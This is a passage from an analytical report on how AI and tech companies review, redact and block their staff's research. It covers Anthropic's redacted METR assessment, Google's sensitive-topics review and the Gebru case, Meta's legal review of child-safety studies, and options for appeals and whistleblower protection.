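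Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. He asked the company to provide, within a week, either the full text of the November assessment or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White called the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could speed up other developers. White also conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

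| Date in 2026 | Source | Reason for withholding | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Footnotes that METR checked | Intellectual property (four redactions); public safety (one) | Commercial and hazard, labelled separately |
| 13 October | Reuters' sources | Trade secrets | Commercial |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Useful to malicious actors, or commercially sensitive | Both, for unspecified material |
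| 5 November | Anthropic, quoted by METR | Could accelerate other AI developers | Either |
| 4 December | White | Commercially sensitive, and could accelerate other developers | Commercial, possibly both |

After October, the explanations no longer mention malicious actors. They refer instead to accelerating other developers, which could mean lost sales or a dangerous race. Later in the letter, White mentioned Amodei's call to slow AI development, but did not offer it as a reason for the redactions. To Anthropic's credit, it did not present a commercial reason as a safety one. But White gave a single explanation for all the redactions, although in March the company had explained each of the five separately.

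Byrne (2026), replying the same day, took the reason to be commercial. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing such material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI firms put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is right. A commercial secret loses its value when competitors read it, and a parliamentary committee does not compete with Anthropic. The company could fairly worry about leaks, since politicians and their staff are unlikely to take precautions like METR's, but it could let a few members read the text in a supervised room. White's letter also gave no date when any of the evidence might become public. If the secrets are mainly about how Anthropic currently trains and uses its models, they should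 lose much of their value in a year or two, so setting an end date for the secrecy would do the company little harm.

### What carries over to employed authors

The redaction statement would transfer most easily. An author could state in the paper that the company removed material, on what ground, and whether the conclusions depend on it. The company would keep its secret, and readers would know that the gap was deliberate. The author should write the statement, because the company is badly placed to judge whether the material it removed mattered.

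A lab could also copy the limits on what review is for. In the March 2026 review, Anthropic had a general power to veto publication, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. An employer will not give up its veto over everything its staff write, but it could do so for particular kinds of work, such as safety evaluations of its own products. Reviewers could then remove a secret from such a paper but not block the paper's publication.

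Redaction works less well for many employees' papers than for an evaluator's report. In November, redaction removed most of METR's best evidence but left its main conclusion intact. A paper that presents a new training method has little left without it, so its author usually needs an early release date more than careful editing.

METR's bargaining power is the feature that transfers least well to employees. METR can decline to sign an agreement or refuse to put its name to a report, which deprives the company of an endorsement the public might believe. Even so, METR admits that its need for good relations affected what it contested. An employee depends on the company for a salary and a career, and few have a reputation like Nicholas Carlini's to bargain with.

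Byrne could ask for the missing evidence because METR had said publicly that it existed. But when a lab refuses an employee's paper, outsiders do not know there is anything to ask for unless the lab publishes its count of refusals by ground.

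## Keeping reviewers independent of product and communications teams

Separate codes for hazards and trade secrets do little good if the reviewer who applies them works for the team whose product the paper criticises. Even without orders, someone who built the product will naturally see an awkward finding as premature or unfair. A lab can call its reviewers independent without committing to much, so authors and outsiders need to ask questions whose answers they can check.

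### Five tests of independence

| Question | Where to look | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the reviewer report to? | The organisation chart, followed upwards | The reviewer and a product or communications team share a boss below the chief executive |
| Who sets the reviewer's pay? | The names of the people who write the performance review and approve the bonus | One of them runs a product that the papers discuss |
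| Does the reviewer hold product targets? | The reviewer's written goals for the year | Goals for users, sales, launch dates or press coverage |
| Can someone overrule the reviewer in private? | The record of decisions, including the author's copy | A verdict changes without a name or a reason |
| Must the reviewer step aside from cases that touch their own work? | The rule, and a list of the times reviewers have used it | No rule, or a rule that nobody has ever used |

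The first test is how far up the company the reviewers' reporting line meets those of the product and communications teams, since all reporting lines meet at the top. OpenAI's economists would fail this test because they report to the executive in charge of the company's public affairs. A council like Google DeepMind's would also fail because a chief operating officer co-chairs it.

Pay and targets can influence a reviewer even when nobody mentions the paper. Sattizahn (2025), a Meta researcher from 2018 to 2024, described such incentives to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*. According to the statement, product teams on Facebook Marketplace rejected simple safety measures for fear of reducing engagement (how much people use a product), which largely determined their success and bonuses. Sattizahn is a fierce critic of Meta, but the way bonuses were calculated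 is easy to check. A reviewer whose bonus depended on engagement would lose money by approving a paper that drove users away.

The pay test can't remove every financial interest, since staff at AI companies often own shares, and only an outside reviewer has no stake at all. But one embarrassing paper will rarely move a large company's share price, while it might well cost a product manager a bonus.

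An executive may have good reasons to overrule a reviewer, so the fourth test is only whether the executive leaves a record that the author can read.

A lab needs a written list of the conflicts that require recusal, meaning that the reviewer steps aside from the case. A sensible list would cover papers by the reviewer's recent co-authors, papers that compete with the reviewer's own unpublished work, and papers about a product the reviewer helped build. In a narrow field these rules might exclude everyone qualified, so the lab should name deputies from other teams in advance. A reviewer who steps aside can still answer factual questions.

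### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google brought its lawyers, policy staff and public relations staff into the review of research on dozens of subjects. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin revealed the policy that December in Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), using internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with researchers. Three employees told them the policy began in June.

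Google asked researchers to consult the three departments before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included the oil industry, China, Iran, Israel, COVID-19, religion, insurance, self-driving vehicles and recommendation systems. Research on some of these subjects could plausibly lead to harm or legal trouble. But the list also covered bias in Google's own services, so researchers who wanted to test a Google product for bias first had to consult the departments responsible for defending it.

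Dave and Dastin documented changes to three papers. The first was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager asked the authors to take care with its tone but said they need not hide the real challenges. The authors removed YouTube's name, and a researcher later told reviewers that they had removed every reference to Google products. The draft had raised concerns that these systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. Apparently as a result of the request, the published version instead said that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

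The published paper also gave no credit to Google's researchers, and the reporters could not find out why.

The change to the second paper, on understanding foreign languages, was much milder. According to one source, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes after company reviewers asked them to. In the published text, the authors say in one sentence that they used Google Translate and in another that they reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations, so an attentive reader can still connect the two.

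The third paper found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter book. Its approval took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. One of its authors was Nicholas Carlini, who left Google DeepMind four years later over publication rules. In February 2021 Carlini wrote to hundreds of colleagues about what the lawyers had changed, according to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. The lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", the finding about copyrighted content, and references to Google technology.

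Google disputed that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no objection to the subject but had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately. This is a good explanation for removing "breach", which has a legal meaning that a computer scientist might not intend, but a poor one for replacing "dangers" or deleting the names of Google's systems. However, Carlini's email is the only detailed public account of these edits, and Google may have had reasons for individual changes that it did not share with reporters.

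Google's defenders could also note that Reuters found three altered papers, while Jeff Dean, the head of research, said the company's researchers had published more than 200 on responsible AI in the previous year. But reporters could count only the papers they heard about, and the review could also have discouraged researchers from starting projects. Four staff researchers, including the senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters they thought Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of potential harms. Reuters could not establish whether the paper behind Timnit Gebru's dismissal had gone through the new review.

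At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean conceded that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules, and Ghahramani told staff that the company had to get comfortable with self-critical research. In the remarks Reuters reported, neither promised to remove public relations staff from the process.

### Meta's lawyers and research on children

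In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees alleged that the company's lawyers intervened while researchers were still deciding what to ask, much earlier than at Google, where lawyers edited a finished paper. The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports their claim that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research on Meta's virtual reality products. The researchers trace the practice to 2021, when another employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal findings about harm to teenagers. Most of the disputed work was for Meta's own use, so this was not publication review, but if lawyers prevent researchers from collecting data, there are no findings to publish.

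Sattizahn says each researcher on a sensitive subject had an assigned "legal partner" who had to approve plans, data and reports at every stage. In one example from *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025), a study found that virtual reality caused some users emotional harm, particularly women, and a lawyer then told Sattizahn to remove all questions about emotion and psychological well-being from future surveys. When Sattizahn objected, the lawyer reportedly replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

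In *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*, Serino reported that a Meta spokesperson said the allegations were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Meta also said that lawyers could not approve or reject projects and never edit results. It said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. It attributed the deletion of some data to privacy laws that protect young children.

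Sattizahn answered that the six had never alleged a blanket ban and had done many of the 180 studies themselves. Sattizahn also wrote that, in the case of the deleted data, the researchers had interviewed a parent with her consent and gathered nothing that identified the child. The number of approved studies cannot show whether lawyers altered them, and the same was true of Google's 200 papers. A second former researcher, Cayce Savage, also rejects the company's account in answers to the senators (*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, 2025).

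Court records give the allegations some support. In October 2025 a judge in Washington read four internal documents from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work on teenagers to reduce Meta's legal liability. Meta did not dispute the documents' accuracy. The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to further misconduct, but stressed that she was not deciding whether it had. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

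Two California courts reviewed the same four documents in January 2026 and ruled for Meta. One relied on sworn statements from employees and on the survival of the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice. The other held that a company may keep legal advice about its research confidential, including advice on whether to publish, if it does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. In July an appeal court in Washington denied Meta's petition to overturn the first judge's order, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The courts disagreed much more about whether Meta's opponents could read the advice than about whether the lawyers had given it.

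Lawyers do have a proper role in reviewing a draft. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and NetChoice, both business groups, filed in support of Meta, points out that employees sometimes present a guess as the company's conclusion, or write "this is negligence" without knowing the term's legal meaning. A lawyer who corrects such errors makes the paper more accurate.

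Meta's legal partners might also have passed the first of the five tests, because lawyers usually report to a legal department rather than a product team. But limiting the company's liability was apparently part of their job, and a finding of harm increases liability. So a lab needs to ask what a reviewer is supposed to protect as well as whom the reviewer works for.

Legal review also creates a problem for the fourth test. If legal advice is confidential, an author's outside supporters may never learn why a sentence was removed. This gives a communications manager who wants a softer tone a reason to send the request through a lawyer. A lab can limit the problem by saving a copy of the paper before each review and recording every comment that isn't legal advice in a file the author can read.

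According to court filings summarised by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, a Meta study found that people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week became less anxious, depressed and lonely. Meta allegedly stopped the study, did not release the results, and blamed harmful media coverage. An unnamed employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that had hidden what it knew about cigarettes. If the summary is accurate, Meta withheld the findings at least partly to protect its reputation.

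### The 2020 election studies

Meta had earlier accepted much tighter limits on its power over research about itself. For the 2020 US election, 17 academics worked with Meta's researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. The academics stipulated at the start that they would publish whatever they found, without interference from the company, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had not paid the academics and that they did not answer to it. An outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched the work throughout so that he could comment on it publicly.

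The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. They found that changing people's feeds had not measurably shifted their political attitudes, which suited Meta. But CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics' announcement, also reports that the company's algorithms strongly influenced what people saw and that liberals and conservatives saw very different political news. A communications department would probably have preferred to omit those findings, so their publication is some evidence that Meta kept its promise.

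Wagner argued in *Science*, under the title "Independence by Permission", that the research was independent only because Meta had allowed it to be. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes his conclusion that the studies were rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but that the project was "not a model for future industry academy collaborations".

Wagner objected mainly to what happened before there were any findings to publish. Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no large effects, and they pushed to finish those papers first, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*. Wagner said this could look like an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring and so discourage regulation. It might equally have been ordinary scheduling. Either way, the company influenced what the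 public learned first without editing the papers.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Academics who produced the studies disagreed with Meta's interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. The agreement that gave them control of their papers did not extend to Meta's blog.

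The political scientist Kevin Munger endorsed Wagner's assessment and joked in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that readers could tell the academics were independent because Meta's press release used the word 18 times. Munger later argued that regulators should compel platforms to disclose their own effects, according to Giglietto in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*. Times Higher Education reported in *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) that people involved in the project valued the data but warned against repeating the arrangement.

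For its next programme, Meta announced in January 2024 that the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, would select outside studies of Instagram and well-being. But Meta kept the right to evaluate each request for data, which Sattizahn considers a veto, and the data would not include the posts people had seen. Protecting users' privacy is a good reason for some of these limits, but they also let the company decide which questions researchers can answer.

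An internal reviewer who passes all five tests can still be in the same position, seeing only the papers that product managers choose to send, when it suits those managers. The lab should therefore let its reviewers call in any paper and decide which to read first.

A company can usually withdraw its reviewers' independence unless someone outside the company guarantees it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $12.7 billion to settle claims by US states over children's use of its apps. Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* reports that Meta and a committee of state attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents. The auditor can take concerns directly to the states. The audit covers Meta's promised changes to its products, not its research. Few labs would accept a similar arrangement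 for papers unless a court or a law required it.

### Giving facts without holding a vote

Product teams should have some part in publication review because they know things that reviewers don't. An engineer can tell a reviewer that a design detail is in the next release, or that the company abandoned it last year. The engineer may also remember that a supposed secret is already in a patent or a user manual, which would let the author keep a passage that a cautious reviewer would have cut. Product teams also know which security flaws haven't been fixed yet.

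None of this requires a vote. In the earlier voting model, a majority of five impartial judges wrongly blocks a moderately beneficial paper 17% of the time. Suppose the paper embarrasses a product, and a product manager who always votes against such papers replaces one of the five judges. Suppose also that having the product team's facts halves the typical size of the judges' errors.

| What the product team contributes | Beneficial paper wrongly blocked |
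|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% |
| Facts, but no vote | 3% |
| A vote, but no facts | 36% |
| Facts and a vote | 12% |

On these assumptions, all the benefit of including product managers comes from the information they provide, and their votes only make the decision worse. With two such managers among the five judges and no new facts, the panel would block the paper 67% of the time. Real product managers will sometimes vote for an awkward paper, and their facts may help less than assumed here.

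The reviewer can use a short form to ask the product team which passages contain secrets, what is already public, which flaws are still unfixed and when the team will fix them, and whether the paper makes any factual errors. The form has no space for suggested wording. A named person answers within five working days and attaches evidence. The author sees the answers, except for any detail that would be dangerous to share, and can dispute them.

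The changes at Google show how this would work in practice.

| Change | Fact that could justify it | If nobody can supply that fact |
|---|---|---|
| Removing YouTube's name | The claims do not apply to YouTube | The name stays |
| Softening Google Translate's mistakes | The authors miscounted, or tested an old version | The sentence stays |
| Removing "breach" | The finding does not meet the legal definition | The word stays |
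| Replacing "dangers" with "risks" | None is apparent | The word stays |

Legal staff can use the same form. If a lawyer points out that a paper would break a contract, the reviewer has to act on it. If an executive wants to withhold a true finding because a lawyer warns that it might help someone sue the company, the executive should sign the decision and record the reason as commercial or reputational, not as a hazard.

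Communications staff need even less influence over the text. They should receive the final version a few days before release, so they can prepare for questions and write a response if the company disagrees with the paper. Clegg's blog post was such a response to the election studies. The academics could object to his interpretation in public, and readers could compare it with the papers.

Product teams may also give misleading answers. For example, a manager could call an old technique secret. The reviewer can ask an engineer from another team to check a doubtful claim and compare the forms with later events. If a team calls a method a vital secret in March and presents it at a trade fair in May, the reviewer should ask that team for stronger evidence next time.

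## Appeals and dissent when a paper is blocked

Even an impartial reviewer who has all the facts will block some papers that should have been published. In the earlier voting model, a single unbiased judge wrongly blocks a moderately beneficial paper 31% of the time. An author who appeals asks someone other than the first decider to reconsider the refusal. A dissent channel is a protected route for raising disagreement, but the people who run it may have no power to change the decision. An author who mistakes it for an appeal may get a sympathetic hearing and still be unable to publish.

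### Six tests of an appeal

| Test | What the author should get | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The ground for refusal, the passages concerned and the decider's name | The author cannot answer the objection, and the reasons can change later |
| A stated standard | The rule the paper failed, in a form authors could read beforehand | Reviewers can apply a stricter rule to an awkward paper |
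| A different decider | Someone who neither took part in the refusal nor reports to a person who did | The first decider defends the first decision |
| A deadline | A date for the answer, and a default if nobody meets it | The conference passes and the dispute becomes pointless |
| Real remedies | A decider who can release the paper, shorten an embargo or order a new review | The appeal ends in advice that the first decider can ignore |
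| Protection from retaliation | A ban on penalising the appeal, and an outside check on any dismissal soon after it | Only authors with other job offers appeal |

The third test is the hardest to meet, because many refusals come from near the top of the company. If the head of research has refused a paper, nobody in the research division can hear the appeal independently. The lab would need a board committee to hear it, or an outsider already cleared to read confidential work.

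None of the policies described so far from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft gives authors a right of appeal, though the companies may have unpublished internal rules. Rohin Shah describes escalating bad decisions at Google DeepMind until the team got the right one. This is an informal appeal, and it depends on a team leader who is willing to keep pushing.

### Timnit Gebru's paper

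Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru in 2020 fails most of these tests. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she co-wrote, argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and can fool readers into thinking the models understand what they write. Google had already approved the paper when Gebru's manager's manager told her in November to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees.

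Jeff Dean, then head of research, said afterwards that the paper had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. The authors could have answered both criticisms by adding references or by arguing that the newer work did not solve the problem. But Gebru received no written reasons; her manager only read an anonymous document to her.

Google had a stated rule about timing, which set a two-week review period. Dean said the authors had broken it. That was a fair reason to finish the review before the paper appeared, but a weak reason to withdraw it, since the conference was not until March 2021 and left plenty of time for revisions. It is less clear whether Google had a stated rule about citing enough research. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality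 of the literature review.

The offer to let the paper go ahead without Google employees' names suggests that the company's concern was its reputation. Removing the names would have kept Google from being associated with the paper, but it would not have reduced any danger the paper posed or filled any gaps in its survey of the research. A company may reasonably not want its name on work it considers poor, but that concern does not call for urgency or secrecy.

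Gebru replied that she would stay only if Google met certain conditions, including naming everyone consulted and sharing their exact feedback. Otherwise, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the review and the company's treatment of women and minority staff. Google rejected her conditions and ended her employment immediately, saying the email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Dean described this as accepting her resignation, but Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

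The two sides disagree mainly about whether a conditional offer to leave counts as a resignation. Other authors had reason to notice that a researcher who contested a refusal was out of the company within days.

Gebru's demand for the reviewers' names also went beyond what most scientists would expect, because journals routinely keep reviewers anonymous. She had some reason to ask, since she had no other way to find out whether a reviewer had a stake in the outcome. A separate person deciding the appeal could have checked for conflicts of interest and given her the objections in writing without naming anyone.

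The conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. Gebru kept her name on it. Some of the other Google authors removed theirs because of their employer, according to a note in the paper. Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, used a thinly disguised pseudonym. Google had fired Mitchell in February, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

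That month, Dean apologised for the handling of Gebru's departure, and Google promised a new process for sensitive exits. Reuters reported that researchers would also get a questionnaire for assessing a project's risks, which should make late surprises rarer. None of the changes Google described gave authors a way to contest a refusal.

### What authors do without an appeal

| Response | What it can achieve | Main cost |
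|---|---|---|
| Negotiate edits | Most of the paper appears | The findings become vaguer, and readers don't know why |
| Remove names or affiliations | The text appears unchanged | The authors lose credit, and readers cannot see who paid for the work |
| Publish after leaving | The author can return to the subject | The company still owns the draft and its secrets |
| Resign | The author is free to do other research | Salary, shares, data and colleagues; the paper stays blocked |
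| Go public | Outside pressure on the company | The author's job, possible legal action, and sometimes the spread of a hazard |

Negotiating is usually the response that hurts the author least, because much of the harm falls on readers. In one of Nicholas Carlini's papers at Google, the authors first wrote that a system raises "concerns". The word was changed to "considerations", and someone reading the final version cannot know that. An author who accepts such changes can at least ask to include a sentence saying that the company required them.

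Researchers who leave a lab in order to publish normally have to repeat the work from public information, because the former employer owns the text and can still enforce its confidentiality terms. Noncompete clauses can also delay them. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year. Google defended the clauses as standard. A finding about a current AI model would be out of date by the time a researcher bound by such a clause could start again elsewhere.

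Resignation can also be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. According to *OpenAI exodus*, he gave up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company, and he still had to keep its secrets. After press reports the following month, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released most former staff from such promises. An author who resigned over a blocked paper would have faced the same choice as Kokotajlo, although his own dispute was not about a paper.

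Going public works best for people the company cannot easily replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the most sought-after researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and enormous leverage over their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. A junior author with one blocked paper has far less influence and may not be able to persuade senior colleagues to help. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee who campaigned against military contracts describes spending several months asking senior, respected people to act, nearly all of whom declined.

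### The DeepMind petition

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work. She then criticised the company in public, although her contract forbade it for life. Her British colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, and dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that staff have been petitioning their managers to remove the terms. One anonymous employee argued that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

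Google replied that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and that staff could raise concerns internally. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that in early November an executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against former staff who criticise it. Google has changed the contract only for new recruits (International Business Times UK, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, 2026).

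Google's assurance is a real concession, and Liguori welcomed it. The petitioners still have good reason to want the contracts amended, because a later executive could withdraw an assurance much more easily than a court could ignore a signed amendment. The change also applies only after someone leaves, so it doesn't help an author who is still employed and wants to complain about a refusal.

Removing non-disparagement clauses would also help former employees less than they might expect. A researcher without one could say publicly that Google had refused a good paper for a bad reason, but a confidentiality clause, which restricts information rather than criticism, could still prevent the researcher from publishing the results.

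Liguori's experience also suggests that an internal channel may achieve little. By her account, she asked to discuss Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel, at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles, and the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. An employer can reasonably limit workplace discussion, but she had no one to ask for a ruling on whether the company had applied the rule fairly.

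A union might win authors a stronger right of appeal, because the company could not cancel a collective agreement by rewriting an internal policy. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the London office was about to vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 people. The organisers want a right to refuse certain work on ethical grounds, but the aims they described did not include a right to publish.

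### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 in a dispute about handling sensitive information. Neither side has described it as a fight over a blocked paper, but it is relevant to authors, who have to discuss unpublished findings with outsiders under the same kind of rules. The three were Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, who managed programmes on the safety team.

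OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and has not published the specific violations.

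The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak said the company told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. In their joint letter, they say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents, and they deny leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

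Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing other employees or confidential work, and both the company and the three researchers have an obvious interest in how people see the dismissal. But confidentiality is a poor justification for not giving the researchers written reasons, since they already know which documents they shared and with whom.

On 8 October the fired researchers published their letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they had already sent it to three OpenAI oversight bodies: the Mission Advisory Council, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. This amounted to an improvised appeal after the decision had taken effect. The Safety Advisory Group was an unpromising recipient because it mainly advises the leaders who appoint it.

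The letter warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible even if OpenAI was right about the violations, since employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. Twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect the company's whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

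Google, in Mitchell's case, and OpenAI, in this one, both said they had dismissed someone for mishandling information. Each person had challenged the company or worked closely with outsiders. Such a charge may be true and still be a pretext, so a protection that forbids only open punishment for dissent would miss many of the cases authors fear. The lab should have someone outside the management chain examine any dismissal that comes within, say, a year of an appeal and compare it with how the company treated similar breaches by other staff.

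### What whistleblower rules protect

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Some of those risks are now regulated, but the argument still applies to most blocked papers.

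California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives special protections to employees of companies that develop the most powerful AI models if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

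Suppose a company blocks a paper showing that its chatbot performs worse than a competitor's. The finding is embarrassing but reveals neither a crime nor a catastrophe, so SB 53 would not help the author. It probably would not help an economist whose paper on job losses was blocked either, and the economist might not be a covered employee.

The author would have a much stronger case if the paper showed that the company's model gave expert help with a biological weapon and the company had publicly denied this. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the results could be evidence of a violation. The law would protect the author for reporting them to the attorney general, but it would not entitle the author to post the paper online. It shouldn't do so when the paper poses a real weapons hazard.

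Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers a wider range of people, including contractors and former staff. Organisations must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and normally respond within three months. The directive can also protect public disclosure, for example when the authorities have received a report and not acted in time, or when there is an imminent danger to the public. However, it protects an author only for reporting a breach of law, and a company rarely breaks the law by refusing to publish its own research.

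DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU and rely on British law. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract cannot prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which generally means revealing, in the public interest, certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The lifetime clause therefore could not lawfully stop staff from making such disclosures.

Company policies can cover more than the law does. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lets employees report suspected violations of company policy as well as of law, and forbids retaliation against them. The company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" in its reply to the 2024 letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). An author could use such a policy if reviewers had broken a written rule, perhaps by missing a deadline or letting someone with a conflict of interest decide. This would not work if the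 company had no written standard for refusing papers, because the reviewers would have had no rule to break.

It also matters who receives the complaint. In the *Letter to OpenAI* from the Office of Senator Schatz, US senators asked the company to describe its whistleblower channels "and to whom those channels report". A hotline that reports to the executive who refused the paper would fail the test of having a different decision-maker, even if it kept the caller's name confidential.

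### Models from government

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for employees who think the agency has made a technical mistake. Under its Management Directive 10.159, an employee who cannot resolve a disagreement informally can file a differing professional opinion. A manager then appoints a panel of three people who were not involved in the disputed decision, including one chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel investigates and writes a report. A senior manager then decides the case, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. The directive forbids retaliation, and the employee can ask the agency to publish the case file with sensitive information removed.

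This procedure meets more of the six tests than anything AI labs have published. Letting the employee suggest a panel member is particularly useful because it makes it harder for a manager to choose three people who already agree. A lab could easily copy that feature.

An employee who uses the procedure can still lose, and may wait a long time for an answer. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that it should shut down until the agency had shown that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his final appeal more than a year after his 2013 filing. It then published the file so outside engineers could examine both sides, though the Associated Press had already obtained his confidential filing and reported on it. A year would be too long for a paper about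 a model that the lab will replace in a few months.

The NRC also lets staff who object to a draft document refuse to endorse it and attach their reasons. Similarly, when reviewers at an AI lab insist on edits, the author could accept the changes but add a short statement of disagreement to the file. The lab could release the statement once the information no longer needed to be secret.

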